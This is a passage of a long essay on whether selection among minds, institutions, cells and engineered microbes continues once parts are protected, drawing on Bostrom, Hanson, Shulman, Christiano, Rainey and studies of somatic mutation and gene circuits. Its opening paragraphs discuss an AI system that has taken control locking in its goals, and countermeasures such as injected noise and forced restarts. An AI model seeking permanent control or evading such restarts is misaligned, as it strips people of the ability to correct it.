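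An institution could become nearly permanent in stages. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that a dominant power could first invest just enough to expect a few decades of stability, then use those decades to extend its expected life to a few hundred years, and so on. Its chance of lasting indefinitely is good if the risk of losing control falls fast enough. A regime with a constant 10% risk per century has about one chance in 38,000 of lasting 10,000 years. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each century, the regime has about an 81% chance of never losing control. If the risk fell more slowly, to 10% divided by *n* in the *n*th century, the regime would be certain to lose control eventually.

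People who fear lock-in have begun to look for ways to make it less stable. One proposal is to add random noise to the neural network of an AI system that has taken control, which would also make the system worse at everything else. Another is to build in regular restarts, which might weaken its control over events while it caught up. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recommend restarts as a way to keep goals fixed, so a system that restarted with its original goals might resume the lock-in.

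Exact copying can preserve only the goals that exist when someone is first able to use it. If that takes another thousand years of competition, it will preserve the goals that competition has favoured. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that values, institutions and the distribution of resources might become locked in this century. Tomasik expects much drift first, perhaps enough to make the final values almost completely alien to people today. He thinks it would be a surprising coincidence if, after billions of years of life on Earth, the values that lasted were those of humans in the twenty-first century.

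## Would competition between rival powers undo local control of selection?

An institution can store its founding goals without error and still lose ground to a neighbour with other goals. Bostrom (2004) argues in *The Future of Human Evolution* that this will eventually happen to any power that controls selection only within its own borders. Lasting control would take a **singleton**, Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. A lesser power could copy minds exactly, guarantee that all its members survive, or hold each group's share of wealth fixed, but none of these policies would fix its own share of the world.

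### Outsourced minds and endless work

Bostrom describes two futures in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent beings but eliminates most of what people value. The first begins with uploads, human minds that run as software and can copy themselves. Engineers learn to separate the parts of a mind that do arithmetic, handle language or make decisions, and to connect them to parts of other minds. An upload that rents the best arithmetic module does its accounts more cheaply than one that does its own arithmetic. Uploads that outsource everything gradually displace those that keep all their abilities. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious.

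In the other future, minds stay conscious but give up humour, love, games, art and friendship, because "non-stop high-intensity drudgery" spreads best. Bostrom uses both scenarios to weaken the belief that evolution can be trusted to lead somewhere good, and doesn't predict either one.

Bostrom acknowledges a weak point in each scenario. Mental modules might work well only when tailored to one another, in which case the most efficient unit might be about the size of a human mind. Play and art might also survive as hard-to-fake displays of ability, like a peacock's tail. Bostrom replies that uploads wouldn't need to attract mates, and that an auditor could inspect a mind directly using far fewer resources than a display would take. Some such displays also have little value in themselves, such as the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth.

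Kaj Sotala, in *Technology will destroy human nature*, compares these futures to an experiment from 1967. The biologist Sol Spiegelman put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, then kept moving some of the copies to fresh dishes. The RNA no longer had to make a protein coat or infect anything, and the strands that copied themselves fastest took over. After 74 generations, the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220. Sotala expects minds to lose their human features in the same way once technology makes those features unnecessary.

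Unlike the RNA, which had only one task, a mind in a competitive economy would have many. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) points out that human values came out of Malthusian competition, in which populations grow until resources run short, so competition doesn't always destroy such values. But their origin doesn't guarantee that they will stay useful when minds can copy and rearrange themselves.

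Bostrom thinks people today live in a temporary exception to Malthusian conditions. Few people try to have as many descendants as possible, which would mean donating to sperm or egg banks at every opportunity. Human reproduction is also slow, so economies have been able to outgrow populations. Uploads could double their numbers in days, and even expanding into space would not provide enough room. A civilisation expanding in every direction at the speed of light would control eight times as much space after 200 years as after 100. Over that second century, uploads that doubled their numbers once a year would multiply by about 10³⁰.

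### Why keeping out unwanted minds would fail

If one of these futures is the default, Bostrom sees only two ways to avoid it: preventing unwanted kinds of mind from arising and changing which kinds spread.

Exact copying would help prevent new kinds of mind from arising by almost eliminating accidental changes. But they can also arise without copying errors, when people combine modules, enhance their abilities, learn or grow up. Preventing that might require a completely static society. Bostrom suggests a milder safeguard, in which an upload gives a trusted copy of itself the authority to reverse any change that the original would have rejected.

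Another objection would hold even if no new kind of mind ever arose. Some people alive today would gladly make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to make more. If they were among the first uploads, exact copying would preserve that willingness, and their copies would multiply fastest. This objection is stronger than the one about new kinds of mind because better engineering can't solve the problem. Someone would have to exclude these people from the start, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to do that.

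### Changing what succeeds

Laws and customs already affect which ways of life spread, so a society could deliberately favour the ones it values. Bostrom considers banning outsourcing but prefers to tax it and subsidise the "hobbyists", meaning conscious minds that do things for their own enjoyment. Outsourcing would then continue where it was most useful, and the hobbyists would keep a place in the economy.

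Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that a free market would make this unnecessary, even though people who value hobbyists could pay to support them. Powerful competitors might rob the hobbyists, by force or by getting governments to pass unfair laws. The hobbyists' own values might change. And many people might want hobbyists to exist in the distant future but leave others to pay for it.

The tax policy works well in a world with one government. Suppose hobbyists and outsourcers start with equal wealth, and hobbyists' wealth grows by 3% a year and outsourcers' by 5%. If the government transfers a fifth of the outsourcers' gains to the hobbyists every year, both groups grow by 4% a year and each keeps half the wealth, an example of fixed shares.

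A second power in this example starts with the same wealth and mix of people but has no such tax. Its outsourcers soon own nearly everything, and its overall growth rises towards 5%.

| Year | Untaxed power's wealth, as a multiple of the taxing power's | Taxing power's share of their combined wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.5 | 40% |
| 200 | 3.5 | 22% |
| 500 | 60 | 1.6% |

The tax has stopped selection between the two groups at home, but it also makes the taxing power lose ground abroad. This is what Bostrom means by selection re-emerging at a higher level. If the taxing power's leaders foresaw the losses in the later rows of the table, they might abolish the tax in the first year.

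The taxing power's falling share of wealth is a loss only if its rivals take or use up something that its hobbyists would otherwise have had. In the example, the power's own wealth has grown more than 300-million-fold by year 500, and all its hobbyists could still be alive. Bostrom considers even a shrinking share a disaster, because the faster-growing minds use up space and matter that hobbyists could have put to better use. But he also says that unconscious robots could be good for hobbyists if they made the total large enough, even while the hobbyists' fraction of it fell.

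The table also assumes that humane policies slow growth. Bostrom makes an exception for policies that increase total productivity, and a power with such policies would gain on its rivals. Selection among a few large powers would not build complex adaptations, because by Yudkowsky's conditions the powers are too few and reproduce too rarely. But selection can reduce the power that taxes to 1.6% without building such adaptations.

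### The race for unclaimed space

Selection is hardest to control where nobody owns the resources and whoever arrives first can take them. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models settlers spreading from star to star under these conditions. A "seed" lands at a star or some other source of materials, grows into a colony, and launches more seeds, most of which perish on the way. Hanson assumes that technology has stopped improving, that no one can enforce property rights over empty stars, and that settlers' habits vary enough for selection to act on them.

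The main result is that, at the front of the expansion, only one seed from each colony survives on average to found another. Suppose a colony grows for ten years, then launches 1,024 seeds at half the speed of light, and half the remaining seeds fail with every light-year. If each colony sends its seeds to stars nine light-years away, two survive on average, and the settlers double in number every 28 years. If it sends them to stars ten light-years away, only one survives on average, but the settlers advance ten light-years every 30 years. After 1,000 years, they are about 12 light-years ahead of those who travel nine light-years at a time. Settlers who travelled 11 light-years at a time would move faster still, but they would die out because only half a seed per colony would survive on average.

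In general, whenever more than one seed per colony survives, some settlers can give up the surplus in exchange for speed and pull ahead. If R is the resources a colony has built up, C the cost of a seed, and A the number of seeds that must set out for one to arrive, the expected number of new colonies is

G = R / (C × A)

The leading settlers are those with the highest average speed for which G is at least 1. At that speed, G is exactly 1.

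Settlers at the front would make enormous sacrifices to stay there. Hanson calculates that if seeds face a constant risk per light-year, a million seeds that are twice as tough can yield as many survivors as a trillion ordinary ones. If only one ordinary seed in a trillion survives a journey, halving the risk at every point lets one in a million survive. Hanson compares the expansion to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks, because the settlers use up whatever supports fast growth and move on.

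No colony in this race has guaranteed survival, and exact copying would make selection more effective by passing on the fastest strategies unchanged. A government on Earth couldn't easily intervene, because nothing it sent could travel faster than light. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) argues that the crucial period for coordination begins when competitive settlement first becomes possible. While Earth is still growing and innovating rapidly, later and better-equipped expeditions can overtake any rebels. Once growth at home slows, they can no longer catch settlers who have a long enough lead.

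The forecast depends on many generations of settlers. Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably cross a million light-years in one voyage. If people could launch probes directly from one solar system to distant galaxies, there would be far fewer rounds of selection. Hanson gives the whole set of assumptions at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of humanity's descendants in a million years.

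Selection at the front would determine who passed through a region, but only loosely how people lived there afterwards. Hanson notes that a colony could leave a few settlers behind with very little loss of speed, so selection against doing so would be weak. Those settlers could develop the region and, in the model, defend it against later arrivals with few resources. Most of the settled universe might therefore reflect whatever habits the leading settlers happened to have about staying behind.

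### Minds that accept deletion

Competition could also favour groups whose members don't mind dying. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considers emulations, which are uploads made by modelling a human brain in detail. A superorganism is a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

Such a group could save a worker's mind at its most alert, run a fresh copy for each short task, and then delete the copy. Shulman estimates that this might multiply output several times. The group could also try different ways of teaching on thousands or millions of copies and keep only those that learned best. Emulations who cared about their survival would resist. But in a market where wages barely covered the cost of computer time, they might not be able to afford to keep existing.

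The advantage could be greatest in war. Suppose two powers could each destroy the other by striking first, but the attacker would lose 90% of its own population in retaliation. A 90% chance of death would be terrible for ordinary people, but a superorganism would regard the loss as little different from routine deletion. If it could double its numbers every two weeks, it would recover in less than seven weeks.

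A superorganism preserves its parts by making exact copies of an unchanging saved mind, but doesn't guarantee that any copy survives. Regularly replacing the copies also keeps their loyalties from drifting, so one saved mind could staff an entire army or police force. Shulman therefore expects superorganisms to dominate unless some form of global governance controls the competition, but also thinks they would make such governance easier to create.

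Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are hard to maintain in large groups. Evolution has produced strong loyalty within bodies and small teams but much less within species and nations. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and merging what they have learned into one mind may not be easy. If every task goes to a fresh copy of the same mind, that mind may do each job worse than a specialist would. Hanson also thinks property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits more easily. For example, an emulation could agree before being copied that the copy's life would end when it could no longer pay for its computer time.

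Hanson's reply is convincing about ordinary work. Even if the benefits of sharing values outweigh the drawbacks, sharing them may only make organisations somewhat larger than they are today. The reply is less convincing about the war example, because two powers that can destroy each other have no court above them to enforce a contract. A group also wouldn't have to span the world to gain from being willing to accept enormous losses.

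### Gathering first and spending later

Bostrom assumes that agents with humane values will act on them while competing, and so fall behind. Paul Christiano disputes this in *Why might the future be good* (2013), arguing that anyone who cares about the distant future has reason to survive, gather resources and resist rivals, whatever they eventually want the resources for. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people wouldn't begin by making people happy while a selfish rival took everything else. Both would compete for resources in much the same way, and selection would favour patience over selfishness.

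The cost of spending early can be very large. Suppose two groups each start with $1 million and earn 3% a year. One reinvests everything, and the other gives away 1% of its wealth at the end of each year. After 500 years the saver has about $2.6 trillion and the giver about $17 billion, less than 1% of their combined wealth. The giver has also given away about $9 billion, but the saver, if altruistic, could now spend almost 300 times as much.

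Much of the giver's loss comes from repeating the gift every year, which keeps reducing its share. If the giver had donated half its money only once, at the start, and then reinvested everything, it would hold a third of the total in every later year.

Carl Shulman applied similar reasoning to space colonisation in 2012. If one civilisation wants to fill the stars with happy lives and another only wants to spread, the first can also spread as fast as possible and create the happy lives later. Its probes need to carry only a few extra instructions, which might slow them by one part in a trillion. They would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after the rival's probes had travelled 10 billion light-years. The expansion of the universe limits how many galaxies anyone can reach, so the race couldn't go on long enough for this delay to matter.

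If this reply is right, competition would threaten a civilisation's values less than its resources. While the race lasted, both civilisations would have reason to burn fuel and dismantle planets for small gains in speed. The patient civilisation could stop once no territory was left, but it couldn't recover what it had already burned.

Christiano thinks selection has favored patience less in the past because animals rarely plan far ahead and parents can't choose their children's values, so people who care about the distant future may have descendants who don't. Machines that could store their goals reliably and pass them on exactly would remove this obstacle. Selection would then favor patient agents until few others remained. If those agents all saved at the same rate and earned the same returns, their shares of wealth would stop changing, whatever their values.

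### Doubts about patience

Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, agrees that patient altruists may survive but doubts that patience favours altruism. Selfish people can plan ahead too, especially if they expect to live for billions of years. It is also unclear how someone planning a million years ahead could displace a wealthy company that plans shrewdly for the next ten. Rich egoists can invest in AI as easily as altruists can. Tomasik expects altruism to remain a minority value, and thinks competition may remove much of today's altruism because it comes from emotions rather than long-term plans.

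A commenter on Christiano's post argued that minds that plan carefully and keep their values fixed may be slower or more expensive than other kinds, so they might survive as a singleton but lose in open competition. Christiano answered that a competitor unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run, unless it first won an irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else. This exception is important because one such victory would be enough. Christiano also conceded that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence, and put the chance of handling this well between 50% and 90%.

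*Should we expect the future to be good* also questions whether people with today's humane values would make the future good even if they gained disproportionate influence. Patience can keep an agent in the competition, but it doesn't ensure that the agent will use its resources well.

Patient agents also need a time when it is safe to start using their resources. If attackers can easily take a settled star system, its owners have to keep building weapons and may never get to pursue anything else. A commenter on a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the chance that defence will have the advantage in space at perhaps 80%, and so estimated that letting "locusts", who care only about expansion, compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value. Phil Torres, by contrast, argues in Nautilus that spreading through space could make human annihilation *more* likely. *Space colonization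 remains the only long-term option for humanity* calls this view largely flawed. The dispute depends on weapons and defences that nobody has built, so the estimates are little more than guesses.

### Treaties and property rights

Rival powers could agree to limit competition without merging. The difficulty is checking that everyone complies, and Shulman's copied minds might help with this. Each side would contribute copies of its trusted minds to joint inspection teams, which would look for violations in every member's territory. The inspectors would run inside a program whose code anyone could examine. They could send only short, public messages, to keep them from passing on hidden secrets, and each would have an independent way to raise the alarm. Regularly resetting them to an earlier state would erase whatever they had learned about a country's defences.

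Such a treaty could impose any of the three forms of preservation. It might require exact copying by banning risky changes to minds, or guarantee survival by forbidding attacks. Neither rule would stop one member from growing faster than another. Keeping members' shares fixed would require limits on growth or regular transfers between members. The fastest-growing members would have the strongest reason to leave because they would have the most to lose.

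Property rights require less and could keep hobbyists from losing what they already own, although Bostrom notes that faster rivals would still claim most of what was unowned. The powers could try to divide the stars before anyone set out, but Hanson thinks such claims would be especially hard to enforce against settlers travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

There is little difference between a strong enough treaty and a singleton. Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a permanent alliance, and even a moral code that includes its own means of enforcement. Bostrom also imagines a war in which advanced minds commit themselves permanently and verifiably to one side. Some hobbyists might bargain their way into the winning alliance, which would be a singleton, and be safe from then on. The claim that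 only a singleton can control evolution is therefore less drastic than it sounds, because any arrangement that reliably stopped competition at the highest level would probably qualify.

### Selection inside a singleton

A singleton has no outside rivals, so it can adopt policies that slow its growth without being outcompeted. It doesn't have to stop selection among its members. Bostrom would allow many ways of life, including some that don't value happiness or consciousness, and would have the singleton intervene only when one threatened the others or the constitution. Firms could still replace one another and ideas could still spread at different rates, but taxes, subsidies and bans would change which succeeded.

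Distance makes this harder to maintain. Bostrom proposes giving every colony a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws and to pass that desire on, and improving safety standards until the chance of defection approaches zero. But the number of colonies would also grow. Suppose it doubles each generation and the first colony has a one-in-a-million chance of defecting. If the risk per colony halves each generation, the expected number of new defections stays at one-millionth per generation, so a defection becomes almost certain if the expansion lasts long enough. If the risk falls to a quarter each generation, the expected total is only about two-millionths, however long the expansion continues. Bostrom adds that the singleton could delay settling space until it had adequate controls.

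Bostrom and Shulman both warn that those controls could also make an oppressive government permanent. Sotala doubts that a singleton would work at all and expects humanity to disappear eventually.

Even a stable singleton might have a lot of conflict inside it. Tomasik compares states to bodies, whose cells mostly follow instructions in the DNA they share. But people within a state compete for money, office and status, and the outcome influences what the state does. A singleton with similar contests would have to keep the winners from rewriting the rules that restrain them.

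## What happens in living systems that protect their parts?

Tomasik's comparison of states to bodies is useful because biologists can measure what the parts of a body do. A human body contains tens of trillions of cells with nearly identical DNA, and it usually holds together for decades. But its cells multiply, mutate and die at different rates, so selection among them is possible. When a larger whole suppresses selection among its parts, Godfrey-Smith calls it **de-Darwinization**. Animals do this mainly through how they begin, reproduce and deal with damaged cells.

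Nearly every animal begins as a single cell. Suppose 1% of the cells available to start new bodies carry a mutation that makes them multiply at the expense of other cells. If each body began as a random clump of 100 cells, about 63% of bodies would contain at least one mutant, which could then outgrow its neighbours. If each body begins as one cell, 1% of bodies consist entirely of mutants and the rest have none. When bodies start with N random cells, an average fraction 1 − 1/N of the genetic variance is within bodies. That is 99% for 100 cells and zero for one, so in a body that begins as one cell, selection among cells cannot act until new mutations arise.

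In most animals, the cells that will produce eggs and sperm separate early from the others. A skin cell that outgrows its neighbours can have many descendants, but they normally die with the body. Animals also have what biologists call policing, in which damaged cells often stop dividing or destroy themselves, and immune cells kill some of those that don't.

DNA repair makes the copying of cells in a body nearly exact. The body also replaces lost cells so that the total stays roughly constant, much like the full population of machines that kept breaking down and replacing one another. But it doesn't guarantee that any particular cell survives or that each cell lineage keeps its share of the total.

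### Mutant clones in healthy tissue

Martincorena, Fowler and colleagues (2018), in *Somatic mutant clones colonize the human esophagus with age*, measured how well this works in the oesophagus, where cells constantly leave the surface and others divide to replace them. They took tissue from nine dead organ donors aged 20 to 75, none with a known history of oesophageal disease, and cut it into 844 pieces of about two square millimetres. All of it looked normal under the microscope. They sequenced 74 genes linked to cancer, deeply enough to detect mutations carried by only a small fraction of a sample's cells.

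Comparing mutations that change a protein with silent ones, which do not, separates selection from chance. Silent mutations give a cell no advantage, so their frequency indicates how many mutations of each kind would have spread enough to be detected without selection. Mutations that cut a protein short were 8.6 times as common as expected without selection. If the ratio of observed to expected mutations is *r*, selection accounts for a fraction 1 − 1/*r* of those observed, which here is 88%. For mutations that swap one building block of a protein for another, the ratio was 2.2 and the fraction 55%.

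Fourteen of the genes showed significant positive selection, meaning that cells with mutations in them spread by displacing their neighbours. The most commonly mutated was NOTCH1, which helps cells mature and stop dividing. NOTCH1 mutations affected 1 to 6% of cells in the three donors under 40, but roughly 30 to 80% in five of the six older donors. The seventeen square centimetres of tissue contained an estimated 3,900 mutations that selection had favoured, about as many as researchers find by sequencing a thousand cancers.

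Most of this selection seems to do little harm. NOTCH1 mutations occur in only about 10% of the corresponding cancers, so they are rarer there than in the normal tissue of many middle-aged people. They may even be protective, since *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium* (Abby, Dentro and colleagues, 2023) found that they impair tumour growth. TP53 mutations are more dangerous because the gene normally helps to stop damaged cells from dividing, and losing it weakens the body's control over its cells. Only 5 to 10% of the normal tissue had a TP53 mutation, compared with more than 90% of the cancers. A cancer usually needs several such changes, and a clone that has spread widely has more cells in which the next one can occur.

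Nine donors is a small sample, but a much larger study of the mouth found the same kind of selection. Lawson, Abascal and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic mutation and selection at population scale*, sequenced cheek swabs from 1,042 volunteers. They found 46 genes under positive selection and about 62,000 favoured mutations. In older people, 10 to 20% of cheek cells carried a favoured mutation. Selection also removed some mutants. In 17 genes that cells need to live, mutations that cut the protein short were 31% rarer than expected.

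The shape of a tissue affects how far a clone can spread. The stomach lining is divided into glands, each populated by the descendants of one cell. Mutant clones occupy only about 8% of the lining by age 60, according to *The somatic mutation landscape of normal gastric epithelium* (2025). The narrow tubes of the testis may confine clones in a similar way.

Selection among cells occurs even in the separate germ line. Neville, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sperm sequencing reveals extensive positive selection in the male germline*, studied 81 semen samples from 57 men aged 24 to 75. Mutations built up about eight times more slowly in sperm than in blood, but 40 genes still showed positive selection. The selected mutations in these genes help sperm-producing stem cells multiply, and many of them cause disease in children. The share of sperm with a probable disease-causing mutation rose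 from 2% at age 30 to 4.5% at 70, nearly three times what mutation alone would produce.

Selection among people then works in the opposite direction. Thirty of the 31 newly identified genes had an excess of disabling mutations in sperm, yet most of them have fewer such mutations in the general population than expected by chance. People who inherit these mutations presumably survive or reproduce less often. Selection among people removes much of the damage that still gets through after the body slows selection among its germ cells.

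### Selection the body needs

The immune system depends on selection among cells. In 1957 the immunologist Frank Macfarlane Burnet proposed that the body makes a huge variety of immune cells in advance and that an infection causes the matching ones to multiply. Later work confirmed this and found that one type, the B cell, also evolves during the infection. B cells mutate their antibody genes at about one error per thousand bases per division, roughly a million times the normal rate. Those whose antibodies bind the invader more tightly get more help from other immune cells and multiply faster. Over a few weeks, repeated rounds of mutation and selection can make the antibodies bind many times more tightly.

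B cells refine antibodies through cumulative selection, which the body suppresses almost everywhere else. No designer could store the right antibody for a virus that doesn't exist yet, so the body preserves the machinery for finding one. It confines the high mutation rate mostly to antibody genes and to special sites in the lymph nodes and spleen, and most of the new cells die when the infection ends. But the enzyme that causes the mutations sometimes mutates other genes too, and many lymphomas begin in these B cells.

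### How parts become new individuals

De-Darwinization can also be reversed. A contagious cancer of dogs has passed from animal to animal for thousands of years, and its cells all descend from those of one dog. Tasmanian devils and several kinds of shellfish also have contagious cancers. The cells of these cancers have formed lineages that outlive the body they came from, which normally only eggs and sperm can do.

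Biologists usually explain new kinds of individual by the merger of things that once reproduced separately. Related cells stayed together and became animals, for example, and two unrelated microbes joined to form the complex cell. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey asks whether a lineage could instead produce the new part itself. The new part might stay within its organism, as a duplicated gene does, or become a separate population, as a contagious cancer does. It might also join its maker's cycle of reproduction, and experiments with microbes suggest how. Mutant cells that exploit a simple group can, under the right conditions, become the cells that start new groups, much as eggs and sperm start new bodies.

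Rainey applies the idea to artificial intelligence, which humans make and increasingly rely on. In one scenario, AI systems last and improve through retraining without reproducing. They could change which people have more children, but the combination of human and machine would have no offspring. In another, AI systems reproduce by themselves and form partnerships with people. The clearest candidate for a new individual would come from a rule that gave every child an AI system derived from those its parents used. Pairs of human and machine would then vary, reproduce and resemble their parents, so selection could act on the pair. Something similar could happen to companies if AI systems stored their routines well enough to start new companies that resembled the old ones.

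In past transitions, the parts lost much of their independence. One of the two microbes that formed the complex cell became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the same position, because selection acting on the whole system would not depend on which part made the other.

The argument is openly speculative, and inheritance is currently its weakest part. People pass some settings and subscriptions to their children, but most software companies send the same updates to everyone. A child who receives the newest standard model inherits nothing distinctive from their parents' machine. For selection to act on pairs, families would have to keep different systems and pass them on for generations. The paper is still right about the more general point that suppressing selection among parts doesn't end selection if the wholes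 reproduce and differ.

### Engineered gene circuits

Bioengineers face the problem of de-Darwinization when they design gene circuits that let microbes make a drug or detect a chemical. The circuit uses energy and materials, so a cell whose circuit breaks usually grows faster, and its descendants take over.

Sleight, Bartley and colleagues (2010), in *Designing and engineering evolutionary robust genetic circuits*, measured how soon engineered circuits lose function in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. They grew nine separate populations of each design for about ten generations a day and recorded the circuit's half-life, the number of generations until its output fell by half. One circuit made a fluorescent protein when a chemical signal was present. It contained the same stretch of DNA twice, and in all nine populations a copying slip between the two stretches deleted the DNA between them,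 leaving no function after 20 generations.

| Version of the circuit | Initial output compared with the original | Half-life in generations |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with the repeated stretch | 100% | 7 |
| Repeat removed | similar | 17 |
| Repeat removed, weaker output | about 25% | 125 |

Removing the repeat made the commonest mutation much rarer, but reducing the burden on the cell helped far more. A simple model explains why. Suppose a fraction μ of working cells break in each generation, and the ratio of broken to working cells also grows by a factor of 1 + *s* because broken cells multiply faster. In a large population, broken cells reach half the total after about

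t = ln(1 + s/μ) / ln(1 + s)

generations. With an advantage of 50% and one break per million cells, this takes 32 generations. Making breaks a thousand times rarer extends it to only 49. Halving the advantage extends it to 56, and quartering it to 100. Once a few broken cells exist, their growth matters more than the supply of new ones.

Sleight and colleagues tried to make another circuit last longer by making cells need it. They added a gene to the circuit for resistance to the antibiotic kanamycin. The circuit's half-life was 71 generations without the antibiotic and 78 with it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Mutations elsewhere in the cells' DNA apparently made them resistant without the circuit.

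Later designs link the two functions more closely. One method writes the useful gene inside the sequence of an essential one, so that many mutations damage both. *Synthetic Biology of Plants and Microbes for Agriculture, Environment, and Future Applications* (2026) describes a gene that lasted more than 150 generations in this form but failed after 50 when kept separate. The US Department of Energy's Genomic Science Program reports that a toxin gene, which cells benefit from losing, kept working for over 130 generations.

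The strongest recent result is in *AI-directed gene fusing prolongs the evolutionary half-life of synthetic gene circuits* (Menuhin-Gruman, Arbel-Groissman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wanted yeast to produce human proinsulin, from which the body makes insulin. They deleted an essential yeast gene and put it back joined to the end of the proinsulin gene, with a "leaky" stop signal between the two. The cell usually stops after making proinsulin, but sometimes it reads past the signal and makes the essential protein too. It gets barely enough of that protein, so a mutation that reduces proinsulin production is likely to kill it.

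Ordinary yeast's output of proinsulin fell from 73 to 5 milligrams per litre in 30 days, or 105 generations. In a second experiment, the best leaky design's output fell only from 98 to 83 milligrams per litre in 50 days. If it kept falling by the same percentage each day, it would halve after about 200 days, or some 700 generations. But a steady decline isn't a safe assumption, because yeast with the same joined genes and no stop signal declined at different rates in the two experiments. It kept 70% of its output after 30 days in the first, which would imply about 55% after 50 days, but it kept only 15% after 50 days in the second.

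Williams and Murray (2022), in *Integrase-mediated differentiation circuits improve evolutionary stability of burdensome and toxic functions*, copied the body's own solution by giving bacteria something like a germ line. Progenitor cells carry the burdensome gene switched off, and some of them turn irreversibly into producers. The producers switch the gene on and lose the ability to copy the DNA that protects them from an antibiotic, so they can divide only a few more times. A mutation that breaks the burdensome gene therefore gives progenitors no advantage and can't spread far if it occurs in a producer.

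This still leaves one way for mutants to take over. Becoming a producer removes a cell from the progenitor population just as dying would, so a mutant progenitor that never changes will outgrow the rest. Williams and Murray therefore designed a version in which a progenitor needs two separate mutations to escape. If each has a one-in-a-million chance per division, a population of a billion cells would produce about two thousand single mutants per generation, but both mutations would happen in the same division only about once in a thousand generations. Acquiring them one after the other would be quicker. This version has lower output because progenitors make no product.

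Policing has also been engineered, though so far only in simulation. Sechkar and Steel (2025), in *Model-guided gene circuit design for engineering genetically stable cell populations*, modelled a controller that slows the growth of mutant cells, whichever synthetic gene has broken. Byrom and Darlington (2025), in *Genetic controllers for enhancing the evolutionary longevity of synthetic gene circuits*, modelled controllers that adjust a circuit's output and more than triple its half-life. They also observe that evolution is "never entirely mitigated" in any existing method.

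### Spiegelman's RNA

In Spiegelman's experiment, which Sotala used as a warning about the future of minds, the system gave its parts, RNA molecules, everything they needed except protection from one another. Spiegelman's team supplied the raw materials and the copying enzyme, and gradually shortened the time between transfers to fresh tubes.

In the original 1967 paper, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman reported that the RNA had lost 83% of its length by the 74th transfer, which leaves several hundred bases. Popular accounts usually say it shrank to about 220 bases, but strands of that length came from later experiments.

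A strand a sixth as long takes roughly a sixth of the time to copy. While a full-length strand doubles once, the short one can double six times and leave 64 copies. Even if every old strand had been kept, the long form would therefore have become a negligible share of the total. Exact copying would have prevented this, because no shorter strand could have arisen. The strands could also shrink only so far, because they still needed the sequences that the enzyme recognises. Selection kept whatever copying depended on and discarded the rest, which is why joining a useful gene to an essential one protects the useful gene.

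### Human populations in which nearly all children survive

Rich countries supply most of what children need to survive, so most of the opportunity for selection now comes from differences in fertility. Geneticists can estimate how much of that opportunity results in selection. They add up the small effects of many DNA variants into a score that partly predicts a trait, then check whether people with high scores have more or fewer children.

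*Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (Kong and colleagues, 2017) found that Icelanders with higher genetic scores for education had fewer children and had them later, even after accounting for how much schooling they had received. Among nearly 130,000 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade. At that rate, a fall of one standard deviation would take a thousand years. Because the score captures only some of the relevant genes, Kong and colleagues think the full genetic change could be two or three times as fast.

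Beauchamp (2016), in *Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States*, found selection toward less schooling among older Americans of European ancestry, equivalent to about a month and a half per generation. Physical traits change slowly too. Byars and colleagues (2010), in *Natural selection in a contemporary human population*, used records of women in Framingham, Massachusetts. If the pattern they found continued for ten generations, women would be about two centimetres shorter and a kilogram heavier, and would have their first child about five months earlier.

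These studies refute the idea that selection stops when nearly every child survives. But the effects are small compared with what the variation in fertility would allow, and compared with changes that have other causes. For example, Icelanders and Americans spent more years in school over the same century, even as the genetic scores fell. The scores are also hard to interpret, because a score built from one population can reflect family background as well as the effects of genes.

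A more serious objection to long-range forecasts is that the direction of selection depends on the environment. *Does natural selection favour taller stature among the tallest people on earth?* (Stulp et al., 2015) found that taller men in the Netherlands had more children, whereas in the United States men of average height and shorter women had the most. The link between schooling and number of children can also disappear. *Education, Gender, and Cohort Fertility in the Nordic Countries* (Jalovaara et al., 2019) compared people born from 1940 onwards. Educated women at first had fewer children than other women, but in later generations this difference vanished in every Nordic country studied except Finland. Better-educated men had more children throughout.

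That is a large change within a few decades, whereas the Icelandic trend would need centuries to move the average far. Selection that favours one trait for two generations and another for the next two has little lasting effect. Guaranteed survival has therefore not ended genetic selection in people, but there is no good evidence that the remaining selection is producing cumulative change. Habits and beliefs about family size can spread much faster than genes.

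### What made suppression last

When broken cells have a 50% advantage, making mutations that break the function a thousand times rarer delays the broken cells' takeover by only about 17 generations. Reducing their advantage works better than preventing mutations, and making the broken cells die works better still. The best yeast design has kept most of its output for about 175 generations, and its cells had no easy way to break one function without breaking the other. In the kanamycin experiment, cells did have an easy way, and the benefit of the protection was too small to detect.

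Low mutation rates and tissues that confine clones help bodies suppress selection among their cells well enough to last for decades. Even so, mutant cells can cover most of the surface of the oesophagus by middle age. Animals as a group have lasted for more than half a billion years because each new body starts from one cell before too much damage builds up, and because selection among bodies removes many of those that inherit harmful mutations.

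A single institution or machine civilisation intended to last forever would lack that second safeguard, because it would have no population of rivals to replace it if it went wrong. It could still use the first, as manufacturers already do when they restart failing cultures from frozen stock. Like the daily resets proposed for AI systems, this method works only for parts whose job stays the same. The immune system can't work that way, because each new infection requires something the body has never made before.

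## Do cultures, states and firms go on being selected when they are protected from failure?

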